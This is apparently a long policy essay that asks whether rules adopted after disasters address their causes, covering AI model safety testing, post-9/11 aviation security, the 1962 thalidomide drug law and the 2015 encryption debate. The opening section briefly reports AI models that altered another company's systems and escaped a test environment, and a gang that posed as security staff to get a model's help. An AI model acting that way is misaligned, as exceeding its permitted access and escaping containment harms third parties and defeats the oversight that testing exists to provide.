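| Anthropic's new defences | Direct, for Claude only | Little | In use since October |
| Rule on remote use of chips | Makes training on the copied material harder | Delays stronger Chinese models, open or closed | Issued in November |

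As of early December 2026, American companies can still download and use Chinese open-weight models, unless they are selling to an agency that forbids it. The chip rule may affect open models more than any of the proposed bans would have, because it applies before a model exists and so before anyone can copy it.

### Testing open and closed models alike

Amodei, MacCarthy and Just Security all call for the government to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei would exempt weaker models, such as those from universities and startups. Under Just Security's proposal, a model would have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before its developer could offer it in the United States, and testing would continue after release. China already screens models before public release, but it does so to enforce its content controls.

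This rule would fit the hospital attack much better than a ban on open weights. Testers could have posed as security staff, as the gang did, and found that the model helped them. The rule would bind the provider and also cover the open models the gang might try next.

Recent incidents support treating open-weight and closed models alike. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to excuse the newer model from testing just because anyone will be able to download it. Security researchers say K3 also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

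A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, by distilling it or training it further. I find this unconvincing, since a provider can refuse to train a customer's version, and a distilled copy is a different model. It would be better to test open models with their safeguards removed, because attackers will use them that way.

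If a rule judged every model by how much harm someone could do with what its developer releases, an open model might fail where an equally capable closed one passes, because the closed model's provider can block dangerous requests. Developers of open models would probably call this unfair, even though the standard would be the same for both.

Tests before release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's private testing. They would also do little about a dangerous model that a foreign developer had already published. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible, at least on biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them.

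## Aviation security after September 11

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. They flew two of the planes into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Congress passed an aviation security law ten weeks later and an intelligence law in December 2004, after an official inquiry had published its report. The first law led to reinforced cockpit doors, which addressed one of the main causes of the attacks, but its requirement to screen every checked suitcase did not address any of them. The rules on shoes and liquids came later, in response to other plots.

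### What the inquiry found

The 9/11 Commission, a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats, reported in July 2004. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had relied on several layers of security so that one could fail without disaster. The commission concluded in *Adaptation*, the part of its report about the FAA, that every layer relevant to hijacking had serious flaws.

Agencies had not shared what they knew. The FAA's no-fly list had 12 names, while a State Department list of known and suspected terrorists had about 60,000. Two of the hijackers were on the longer list, but the FAA did not use it. The FBI also did not learn in time that one of the two had an American visa.

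Checkpoint screeners often missed even obvious test items. The guide they followed allowed knives with blades under four inches, and a screener who found one usually gave it back. In 1993 the FAA had rejected a ban on all knives because small ones were hard to detect and the extra false alarms would have lengthened the queues. A computer system picked out several of the hijackers for extra scrutiny, but only of their checked bags. Extra searches of selected passengers' hand luggage had ended in 1997, mainly because of concerns about discrimination and delays, but also because the FAA saw bombs as the main threat.

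Crews had learned to give hijackers what they wanted, land safely and leave the rest to the police. Decades of experience supported this advice, since most hijackers had wanted asylum or the release of prisoners. The cockpit was also easy to enter. The Commission's *Staff Statement 4* notes that the doors of the time could not have kept out someone using force, and that many people had keys.

The 9/11 Commission warned in its executive summary that the plotters were flexible and that nobody can know whether any particular step would have defeated them. The prevention test can therefore show only which measures would have made the attacks harder to carry out.

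### Doors, marshals and screeners

The Aviation and Transportation Security Act of November 2001 created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and led to most of the changes that passengers noticed. Some of its measures had been proposed before the attacks. For example, people in the industry had discussed reinforced cockpit doors early in 2001, and airlines had to install them by April 2003.

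The Commission thought a stronger door would have made little difference under the old advice to cooperate. When the idea came up in 2001, a pilots' union official said he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. But a crew determined to resist would also have struggled behind a door that anyone could force. Either change alone would have achieved little, as in Mackie's cricket match, but together the doors and the new willingness to resist pass the prevention test better than any other measure.

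Passengers' attitude toward hijackers began to change before any government acted. Passengers on United Flight 93 heard by telephone what had happened to the other planes and attacked their hijackers that morning. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act of 2001 then ordered new training for crews.

Before the attacks, the government had 33 armed air marshals, who flew on domestic routes only when travelling to or from an international flight. It has since hired thousands. A marshal on one of the four hijacked planes might have saved that plane, but the United States has tens of thousands of flights a day, and marshals can ride on only a small share of them.

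The Act also replaced private screeners with federal ones. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon 2007) reports that the workforce grew from about 16,200 to 56,000 by the end of 2002, though many of the new staff screened baggage. Training rose from about 12 hours for an X-ray operator to more than 100. Better screeners would have found more of the hijackers' knives but handed them back under the rules at the time, so the change needed to be paired with a ban on blades, which the government imposed after the attacks. Even with the ban, the hijackers might have found another weapon, since they had reportedly been told to carry things that screeners would miss.

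The 2001 Act's requirement to screen all checked baggage for explosives was the measure least related to the cause of the attacks. Airlines had been screening about 5% of checked baggage. No hijacker had put a bomb in a suitcase, and the FAA's preoccupation with bombs was one reason nobody had searched the hijackers' hand luggage properly. The requirement fails the prevention test as a response to September 11, but it is easy to defend as a precaution against bombs, because a bomb in a suitcase had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people.

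| Measure | Cause it addressed | Likely effect on 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced doors | Insecure cockpits | Large, if the crew kept them shut |
| New crew training | Policy of cooperation | Large, with a strong door |
| Air marshals | No armed guards on domestic flights | Large on a flight that had one, but few would |
| Federal screeners | Weak checkpoints | Small without a ban on blades |
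| Ban on blades | Permissive rules | Moderate; other weapons remained |
| Baggage screening | None | None |
| Intelligence law of 2004 | Unshared information | Possibly large; at least two hijackers might not have boarded |

### Shoes and liquids

On 22 December 2001, Richard Reid, a British man, tried to light a bomb in his shoe on an American Airlines flight from Paris to Miami. Passengers and crew overpowered him. Screeners soon began asking travellers to take off their shoes, and the practice became a formal rule in 2006, according to Travel Weekly's *It's official*.

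The rule requiring passengers to remove their shoes was a response to Reid's attempted bombing, not to September 11, and should be judged against that attempt. It targeted the right object, since a bomb in a shoe is easier to find when the shoe is on an X-ray belt. But the TSA's checkpoints are in American airports, and Reid had boarded in Paris. The rule could have stopped him only if French screeners had followed it too.

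The limit on liquids followed a plot to blow up several airliners flying from London to North America with explosives hidden in soft-drink bottles. British police, who had been watching the plotters, arrested them in August 2006 before they had bought tickets. Authorities first banned almost all liquids from cabins, then after a few weeks allowed containers of up to 100 millilitres. That limit would have kept the plotters' bottles out of the cabin, although a group could try to divide an explosive among smaller bottles. Surveillance stopped the plot, and the checkpoints at Heathrow at the time would probably have let the bottles through.

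The shoe rule lasted until July 2025. Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025) reports that the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, attributed the change to new technology and additional layers of screening. If that was the reason, the rule may once have been useful and then become unnecessary. Many other countries had already dropped theirs. *TSA weighs major change to frustrating airport security rule for some travelers* (Margolis, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the TSA was considering whether to allow full water bottles through some checkpoints, so the liquids rule may also end.

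### Security theatre

The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such rules *security theatre*, his term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) quotes his example of office buildings where a guard checks visitors' photo IDs, even though no one has explained how this protects anybody.

Schneier still holds this view of airports. Rahmanan (2026) reports in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* that Schneier considers the cockpit door and passengers' willingness to fight back the most important improvements since 2001. He thinks the rules on shoes, laptops, photo ID, small blades and liquids make nobody safer. But he prefers federal screeners to poorly paid contractors, so his objection is to what the screeners have to do.

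*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) argues that security theatre sometimes has value. It describes a maternity ward where every baby wore an electronic tag that set off an alarm at the door. Strangers had abducted about 233 babies in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000, while one in 145 died in infancy. The tags addressed a tiny risk, but they were cheap and let parents relax. Schneier defends the seals on medicine bottles in the same way. They became common after a series of poisonings in the 1980s, and although a syringe can go through them, they reassured people who were more afraid than they needed to be.

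On this argument, security theatre is useful when people feel less safe than they are, and harmful when it makes them feel safer than they are or uses up money that could protect them. American air travellers in late 2001 plausibly felt less safe than they were. If fear was pushing them into cars, which are more dangerous than planes, then even a measure that did nothing to improve security could have saved lives by bringing them back to flying.

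### Deaths on the road

There is good evidence that fear led people to drive instead of fly. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, compared road accidents after the attacks with the average for 1996 to 2000. Fatal crashes were above that average in each of the twelve months from October 2001. Gigerenzer subtracted nine crashes a month to allow for a slight rise earlier in 2001. That left 1,505 extra fatal crashes, or about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of people who died on the four planes.

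Traffic figures support this explanation. Driving increased most on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance traffic. Driving there was 5.2% higher in the last three months of 2001 than a year earlier, compared with a rise of about 1% before the attacks. The extra driving and the extra deaths disappeared after about a year.

Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, made a higher estimate of 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total. Gigerenzer's figures imply about 112 a month for the same period. The estimates probably differ because Gigerenzer assumed that without the attacks the roads would have been about as deadly as in previous years, whereas Blalock and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for trends, weather and road conditions.

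Neither study could show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* criticises an earlier version of Gigerenzer's work on these grounds, suggesting that it commits the ecological fallacy of drawing conclusions about individuals from totals for a whole population. Gigerenzer concedes that such data cannot rule out every other explanation. He also found an exception to the pattern in Spain. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for two months, but they also drove less, and road deaths fell.

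These totals reflect both fear of terrorism and irritation at airport security. Daniel Simon, one of Blalock's co-authors, told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that the researchers could not separate the two. In their 2007 paper, they isolated part of the security effect by comparing passengers who started their journey at an airport with passengers who changed planes there and took the same flights. They could do this because the TSA had introduced baggage screening at different airports at different times, and connecting passengers did not have their bags screened again.

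Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6% and had no effect on the number changing planes. On trips of under 500 miles from the fifty busiest airports, where driving is a realistic alternative, the number starting a journey fell by about 16%. The paper estimates that in the last quarter of 2002 travellers took 3.2 million fewer air trips because of the screening, and that about 129 people died on the roads as a result.

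This finding counts against the defence of security theatre, at least for this measure. The 6% is a net figure, so if seeing the machines reassured some travellers, the inconvenience put off more. The switch to federal passenger screeners, which also aimed to restore confidence, had little effect on passenger numbers.

Critics of the TSA often say that airport security causes 500 or more road deaths a year. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, traced the claim to Blalock and colleagues. The figure appears to be their estimate for one quarter multiplied by four, which their paper does not justify. Blalock and colleagues could not measure the effect after early 2003, and they expected passengers to return as airports made screening less of a nuisance.

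### What doors and air marshals cost

The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller calculated what the government and airlines were paying for each life saved. In a 2008 paper, they assumed that without the new measures an attack like September 11 would happen once a decade, which amounts to 300 deaths a year. They attributed half of the reduction in risk to security before boarding and divided the other half equally among resistance by passengers and crew, reinforced doors, and air marshals. Each of these three would then reduce the risk by 16.67%, but they cut the marshals' share to 1.67% because they assumed that marshals were on only about a tenth of flights. Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008) quotes the resulting percentages and the annual costs.

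| | Reinforced doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Assumed reduction in risk | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved a year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

Stewart and Mueller compared these results with the $1 million to $10 million per life saved that American regulators usually considered reasonable, and found that the doors were cost-effective but the marshals were not.

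The percentages are guesses, and there is no record of foiled hijackings to base better ones on. But the conclusion holds even if the guesses are far off. If marshals reduced the risk as much as doors did, perhaps because hijackers cannot tell which flights have marshals, each life the marshals saved would still cost $18 million. If attacks came once a century instead of once a decade, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved, still within the range.

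Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, calculated how often attacks would have to be on course to succeed for each security measure to be worth its cost, so they did not have to guess how often terrorists would attack. A second barrier that protects the cockpit while a pilot steps out would be worth its cost if there were one such attack every 200 years. The threshold was one every 50 years for a programme that arms pilots, and more than two a year for air marshals. The calculation leaves out anything else marshals do, such as restraining violent passengers, but that work would have to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to change the result.

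### Covert tests and deterrence

In June 2015 ABC News reported that government testers had carried fake explosives and banned weapons through TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, and the officer who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The head of the TSA lost his post the same day. After fourteen years of reform, screeners were still missing the kinds of items they had missed before 2001, although the testers may have known the system's weaknesses better than a terrorist would. A 2019 government audit found that the TSA had not formally resolved nine weaknesses exposed by covert tests.

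The TSA usually defends its screening by citing the number of dangerous items its officers find, including, recently, a knife hidden in a toothpaste tube. This is weak evidence that screening prevents hijackings, since most people who carry a knife to an airport are not planning to hijack a plane.

Jeffrey Price, who teaches aviation in Denver, defended screening to Rahmanan. He said deterrence is hard to measure, since nobody knows how often screening or another layer of security has prevented an attack. A year without attacks could mean that checkpoints deterred terrorists or that nobody was planning an attack. Price pointed to 1973, when the government began screening all passengers and hijackings of American airliners fell to two, from 26 the year before. Screening was not the only reason for the drop, because the United States and Cuba, the favourite destination of many hijackers, agreed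 that year to prosecute hijackers or return them.

Even a checkpoint that misses most banned items can be a problem for a large group. Suppose each of the nineteen hijackers had carried one banned item and screeners found one item in twenty, roughly as in the 2015 tests. The chance of all nineteen getting through would have been about 38%, so the screeners would probably have found at least one item. That might not have exposed the plot, since a screener who finds a pocketknife may just throw it away. But a planner who needs every member of a team to get through has to take the risk seriously.

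Terrorists seem to pay attention to checkpoints. Reid hid explosives in his shoes and the 2006 plotters planned to hide theirs in drink bottles, and screeners were ignoring both at the time. This supports Price because it suggests that screening deters attackers from using methods it can detect. It also supports Schneier's complaint that each new rule guards against the last plot while the next plotters pick something else. Deterrence is a much stronger argument for screening in general than for banning any particular item, and the TSA has published little that would help anyone judge each ban separately.

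### The door that kept the captain out

Reinforced cockpit doors, the measure with the best record, also helped to cause a disaster. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the plane to descend into the French Alps. The captain had a code for the door, but a pilot inside could block the keypad, a feature meant to keep out hijackers who had forced a flight attendant to reveal the code. The captain tried to break the door down but could not, and all 150 people on board died.

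The same thing had happened in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing 33 people. The designers of the doors had assumed that the danger would come from the cabin. Making the doors harder for a hijacker to get through also made it harder to stop a pilot who wanted to crash.

These deaths do not show that the doors were a mistake. Under Stewart and Mueller's assumptions, the doors save 50 lives a year in the United States alone, while 183 people died in the two crashes. This compares an assumed benefit with actual deaths, however. Airlines can also reduce the danger without weakening the door. American airlines already sent a flight attendant into the cockpit whenever a pilot left it, so that somebody could let the pilot back in. Europe's aviation safety agency recommended the same precaution three days after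 the Germanwings crash, but in 2016 it let airlines decide whether to keep it.

### The second law

The US government took much longer to reorganise intelligence than to change airport security. The Patriot Act of October 2001 made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, but the agencies kept their old structure. In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission listed specific failures and proposed fixes, and President Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act that December.

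The Act created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies and assigned a national centre to combine their information about terrorism. It also required the TSA to take over from the airlines in checking passengers' names against watchlists. This addressed the gap between the FAA's list of 12 names and the State Department's list of 60,000. A complete list could have kept two of the five hijackers off the plane that hit the Pentagon on September 11, although the other three might have gone ahead without them.

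The new system did not always work. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker warned the American embassy in Abuja that his son had become involved with extremists. The son's name went into the national centre's database but not onto the no-fly list, and on Christmas Day he flew from Amsterdam to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

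Congress had an inquiry's findings to work from, but it still added a rule of the older kind. The 2004 Act ordered the TSA to ban cigarette lighters from cabins in response to Reid's shoe bomb, although Reid had used matches, which passengers could still carry. *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007) reports that Kip Hawley, the head of the TSA, lifted the ban after two years because a terrorist could just as easily set off a bomb with a small battery. Hawley called taking people's lighters away "security theater".

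## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Around 1960 a sedative called thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence that it was safe. Congress still passed a new drug law in October 1962. The best-known part requires companies to prove that a new drug works. That rule would not have blocked thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but it helped to remove many ineffective drugs already on sale. Lesser-known parts of the law addressed the loosely run trials through which thalidomide had reached American patients.

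### How Kelsey held up the application

The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide in 1956 as a safer alternative to phenobarbital, a sedative that was dangerous in overdose. Doctors found that it also relieved morning sickness. Companies sold thalidomide in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. By then doctors were seeing clusters of babies whose hands grew directly from their shoulders or whose feet grew directly from their hips. The condition was so rare that most doctors had never seen a case. Late that year a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently traced the cases to thalidomide.

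In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann puts the worldwide total at 8,000 to 10,000 children with birth defects, plus an unknown number of stillbirths. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts more than 2,500 in Germany alone.

The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Clarke writes in *50 Years Ago* that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug when the application reached Kelsey. She had joined the FDA about a month before.

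The law in force dated from 1938. Congress had passed it after a company dissolved a useful drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze and sold the mixture without testing it, killing more than 100 people. In direct response to that disaster, the law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA did not act on an application within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

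Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician, thought Merrell's evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research, and it included no data on long-term use. She sent the application back as incomplete. Merrell complained to her superiors, who supported her. In early 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that thalidomide could damage the nerves in patients' hands and feet. During the war she had worked on how drugs cross the placenta, so she asked Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. She was still waiting for adequate evidence when the news came from Germany, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

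*Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) gives a less flattering account, in which Kelsey had lost part of Merrell's file and kept asking for more information partly to hide the loss. The source is the recollection of a man who worked with her at another time, and the story does not explain why she asked about pregnancy in particular. In either account, the 1938 law gave her enough power to keep thalidomide off the market, but a more compliant reviewer could have let the 60 days run out.

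### The American patients

The 1938 law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for research, and effectively nobody supervised what the doctors did with them. The FDA assumed that a few dozen doctors were trying out thalidomide, but Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 doctors had received more than 2.5 million tablets. They gave thalidomide to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reported as pregnant. The doctors had no legal duty to tell anyone that the drug was experimental.

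The FDA identified 17 American babies with birth defects linked to thalidomide. In about seven cases, the parents had brought the drug from abroad. In the other ten or so, the drug came from Merrell's trials.

### A bill about prices

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. His staff had noticed that several companies were charging identical prices for the same antibiotic, roughly ten times what it cost to make. Kefauver wanted shorter patents and cheaper drugs, but witnesses began to raise a different problem. A former medical director of a drug company testified that drug companies, unlike most industries, sold many of their failures as well as their successes.

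Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. The industry and the American Medical Association opposed it, the White House did not support it, and by mid-1962 his opponents in Congress had gutted it. Newspapers had carried a couple of reports about the birth defects that spring, to little effect. With the proposal still waiting, Kefauver's staff gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide to the Washington Post, which put it on the front page in July. Within weeks, according to Hooper and Henderson, President Kennedy went from opposing the bill to calling it too weak. He signed it on 10 October.

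The 1962 law left out the price controls that Kefauver had originally wanted. It included the part of his bill about whether drugs worked, along with other provisions, some old and some new, on how companies tested, made and advertised them.

### The provisions, one at a time

Congress could not have protected babies in Germany or Britain, so the fair test of each provision is what it would have done for the ten or so American babies harmed through the trials, and for the many more who would have been at risk if the FDA had approved the drug. The list below follows the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

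| Provision | Prevention | Coverage | Causes still in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a drug works | Fails; thalidomide did | Applies to sale, not to trials | All of them |
| FDA oversight of trials | Probably passes; far fewer patients | Passes | Animal tests that miss the danger |
| Patients' consent to trials | Partly; some women would have refused | Passes, with exceptions | Nobody knew what to warn them about |
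| No sale without an FDA decision | Not needed, because Kelsey acted in time | Passes | Weak evidence of safety |
| Prompt reports of side effects | Might have brought a warning sooner | Passes for Merrell | Side effects nobody has noticed |
| Rules on advertising and manufacturing | Fails | Thalidomide was never on sale | All of them |

The efficacy rule addressed the cause of the thalidomide disaster even less than most critics say. Louis Lasagna, a pharmacologist who advised Kefauver, had compared thalidomide with a placebo and found it effective and safe. According to *The Tragedy of Lou Lasagna* (Healy, 2013), no other drug had gone through a placebo-controlled trial before reaching the market. Thalidomide had therefore already done well in the kind of trial the law would make standard.

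Supporters of the rule answer that safety and efficacy should be judged together, because nobody should take a risk for a drug that doesn't work. The FDA had reasoned this way before 1962, when it sometimes asked for proof that a drug for a deadly disease worked. This is a good argument, but in 1960 Kelsey already had some reason to think thalidomide helped people sleep. She did not know what it did to a foetus, and a trial of its effect on sleep would not have shown this.

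The controls on trials addressed what had happened much better. A company now had to send the FDA its laboratory results and a plan before testing a drug on people, and the agency could change or stop the trial. If the agency had limited Merrell to 60 doctors, a generous reading of "a few dozen", and each doctor had treated the same number of patients as before, exposure would have fallen by 95%, and the expected number of injured babies would have fallen from about ten to fewer than one.

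Oversight would have helped less in discovering the danger. Hooper and Henderson quote two drug researchers who think thalidomide would have passed even under the 1962 law, because the rodents in common use would not have shown the defects and an ordinary application included too few births. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* also says that the drug does not harm the offspring of rats and mice. The point about births is less convincing here. Ten affected babies among 624 known pregnancies is about one in 60, and the condition is so rare that two or three cases in one trial should have alarmed anybody who was following the mothers. Merrell's doctors were not following them in any organised way. Even careful follow-up would have come too late for some babies, since the injury occurs months before birth.

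Two common criticisms of the 1962 law are right about its efficacy rule but wrong about the law as a whole. Healy writes that nothing in the law made another thalidomide less likely, and Hooper and Henderson call the disaster an excuse for a bill that had almost nothing to do with it. Even the economist Sam Peltzman, the law's most influential critic, thought alarm about experiments on patients got it through Congress.

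### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, set aside thalidomide and asked whether the efficacy rule was worth its cost to the people who buy medicines. He began by estimating how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. He counted only *new chemical entities*, meaning drugs made of a single compound that nobody had sold before, and fitted this equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

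new drugs in a year = a + b × prescriptions + c × spending on doctors − k × drugs already introduced

The first two quantities, which he took as logarithms from about two years earlier, represent the market size that companies expected. He included the last because a company with plenty of drugs has less need of another. The equation accounted for 80% of the variation over those 15 years. Extended past 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The actual average was 16, and Peltzman attributed the entire gap to the law.

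Fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, they would have given up many new drugs after trying them for a while. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had the same share of prescriptions in their categories, 8.3%, after four years as after one. He concluded that doctors had judged them about right from the start and that the law had little waste to prevent. He then valued the missing drugs using *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers would have paid for something and what they did pay.

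| Effect on consumers, as of 1970 | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| New drugs they never got | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Weaker price competition | Loss of about $50 million |
| Less money spent on useless drugs | Gain of $100–150 million at most, and probably less than half that |

The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year. Peltzman thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well as the law. The economist Mulligan thinks these findings clearly influenced regulatory changes in this century.

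### What the critics got right

The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had started before the law, and it was right. Companies introduced 63 new chemical entities in 1959 and 27 in the year before the law passed. Peltzman attributes that fall to the state of the market, but his equation has four fitted numbers and only 15 years of data, which is too little for great confidence. His comparison with Britain is more persuasive. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971. The law probably did cut the number of new drugs substantially, though nobody can say exactly how much.

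The FDA also argued that the number of really important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. According to Seidman, Peltzman replied that the FDA had decided for itself which drugs were important, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant fall.

Peltzman's claim that useless drugs were rare is much weaker. His test works only if doctors can tell from experience whether a drug is helping, and often they can't, because many patients get better anyway, which is why drug trials use placebos. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who ran the 1973 hearings, made a similar point when he cited a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should hardly use it.

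The best evidence on this question comes from a review that the 1962 law required. The FDA had to re-examine the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. According to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, 180 specialists on 30 panels assessed more than 3,400 drugs. The panels found only 12% of them effective for everything their makers claimed. By 1984 the FDA had nearly finished its final decisions and had classed about a third of the drugs as ineffective.

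That figure probably overstates the waste. Healy says some effective older drugs disappeared because their makers chose not to pay for new trials. But a figure of one third is still hard to reconcile with Peltzman's conclusion that the problem had been trivial.

Part of the explanation may be that the two looked at different drugs. New chemical entities made up about an eighth of the drugs introduced between 1951 and 1962. Most of the rest combined existing drugs, and the American Medical Association's experts criticised these combinations heavily. Peltzman left them out when he used expert opinion to estimate waste, and acknowledged that this might matter.

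Panalba, one such combination, contained two antibiotics and accounted for 12% of its maker Upjohn's income in 1969. The reviewers found no good trials showing the pair worked better than either drug alone, and there was reason to think one of them mainly added side effects. Healy mentions 12 to 15 more deaths a year than expected. Doctors had kept prescribing it in huge quantities, and Upjohn fought its removal as far as the Supreme Court.

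Some of the costs Peltzman measured came from how officials applied the law. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain and found useful treatments that Americans could not get. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff blamed a single official who distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already. The agency then changed its procedures while the efficacy rule stayed in force, and by 1974 Wardell was telling Congress that the agency had improved markedly.

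### A good law for another problem

The law also changed how companies find out whether a drug works. It required "adequate and well-controlled" investigations, which in practice came to mean randomised trials against a placebo. Many companies set up their first serious research programmes to run them. *Reputation and power* (Carpenter, 2010), a political scientist's history of the FDA, devotes a chapter to thalidomide, Kelsey and the rise of trials in phases. A former FDA employee, learninghealthadam, reviewed the book in *How The FDA Remade Drug Development* and takes its central idea to be that the agency's greatest power was to shape concepts, such as what doctors and companies everywhere mean by "safe and effective".

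The trials are expensive. Seidman cites Parke-Davis, whose application for a new drug ran to 430 pages in 1958 and more than 72,000 in 1968. Hooper and Henderson suggest that the law may still be depriving patients of about 60% of the good new drugs they would otherwise have. Their estimate applies Peltzman's figure for the 1960s to the present, which is a large extrapolation.

On balance the efficacy rule looks like a good law, though the FDA applied it too slowly in its first decade. It was still a bad answer to thalidomide. The case for the rule never depended on the disaster. Kefauver's witnesses had described useless drugs and misleading advertisements for two years before most Americans heard of thalidomide, and the later review found that they had been right. A legislator who had started from the birth defects would have written the rules on trials and consent, and might never have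 thought of efficacy.

Passing the rule because of thalidomide made the rule harder to discuss later. When Peltzman's figures came up at the 1973 hearings, an FDA witness replied that the agency could not put a price on a human life or on a baby's missing limbs. However, Peltzman's main estimates were about a rule that would not have prevented those injuries.

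## The 2015 Paris attacks and the case against encryption

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers from the Islamic State killed 130 people in and around Paris. Within a week, American officials and senators had suggested that encrypted messaging played a part, and one senator had promised a law. Investigators later believed that the attackers had used encrypted apps. But the attackers had also used new phones and ordinary text messages, and European police and intelligence services had lost track of several of the men. The American bill failed, so this is a case in which a rule that did not address the incident's cause was proposed but not adopted.

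### What the police wanted before the attacks

The company that runs an ordinary email service can usually read the messages on its servers. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, explains that with *end-to-end encryption*, only the intended recipient can read a message, and every computer in between handles scrambled text. If a court orders the company running the service to hand over a message, the company can't provide a readable copy. Police who seize a phone with encrypted storage face a similar problem.

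Apple and Google announced stronger protection for their phones in September 2014. A month later, James Comey, the director of the FBI, said he wanted the law changed so that companies would have to unlock data when agents had a warrant. Police called their loss of access to such data "going dark". Opponents argued that the change would create a back door that criminals and foreign spies would also find.

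Comey was losing the argument by the following summer. The Washington Post's *Obama faces growing momentum to support widespread encryption* (2015) reported in September that the White House had backed away from legislation, and that officials in the commerce, diplomatic and technology agencies wanted the president to reject it publicly. The newspaper had obtained an August email from Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies. Litt wrote that the legislative environment was "very hostile today" but could turn after a terrorist attack or crime in which encryption "can be shown to have hindered law enforcement". He saw value in "keeping our options open".

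Litt's email described Kingdon's policy window in advance, and he had a proposal waiting. The Intercept (2015) took the email as a sign of how eager some officials were to find examples. That reading is a little harsh, because Litt's condition was that somebody could *show* that encryption had got in the way, which is close to the prevention test. But another official told the Post that the government lacked "the perfect example where you have the dead child or a terrorist act". The day before the Post's story, a senior FBI official, Amy Hess, admitted that the bureau had done "a really bad job" of collecting data on the problem. The officials who wanted a law were short of evidence when the attacks came two months later.

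### The first week

On 16 November, three days after the attacks, the CIA's director, John Brennan, complained of "hand-wringing" over government surveillance and hoped that Paris would be a "wake up call". Shane (2015), in *After Paris Attacks, C.I.A. Director Rekindles Debate Over Surveillance*, thought he was referring mainly to the leaks about the National Security Agency since 2013. Brennan also said that terrorists had "gone to school" on how to hide their activities. Defense One's *Brennan* (2015) ran his remarks under a headline about a wake-up call on encryption, though he had spoken more broadly.

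Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that strongly encrypted systems made America "blind" to its adversaries' communications, and Senator John McCain said "we're going to have legislation", according to Fortune (2015).

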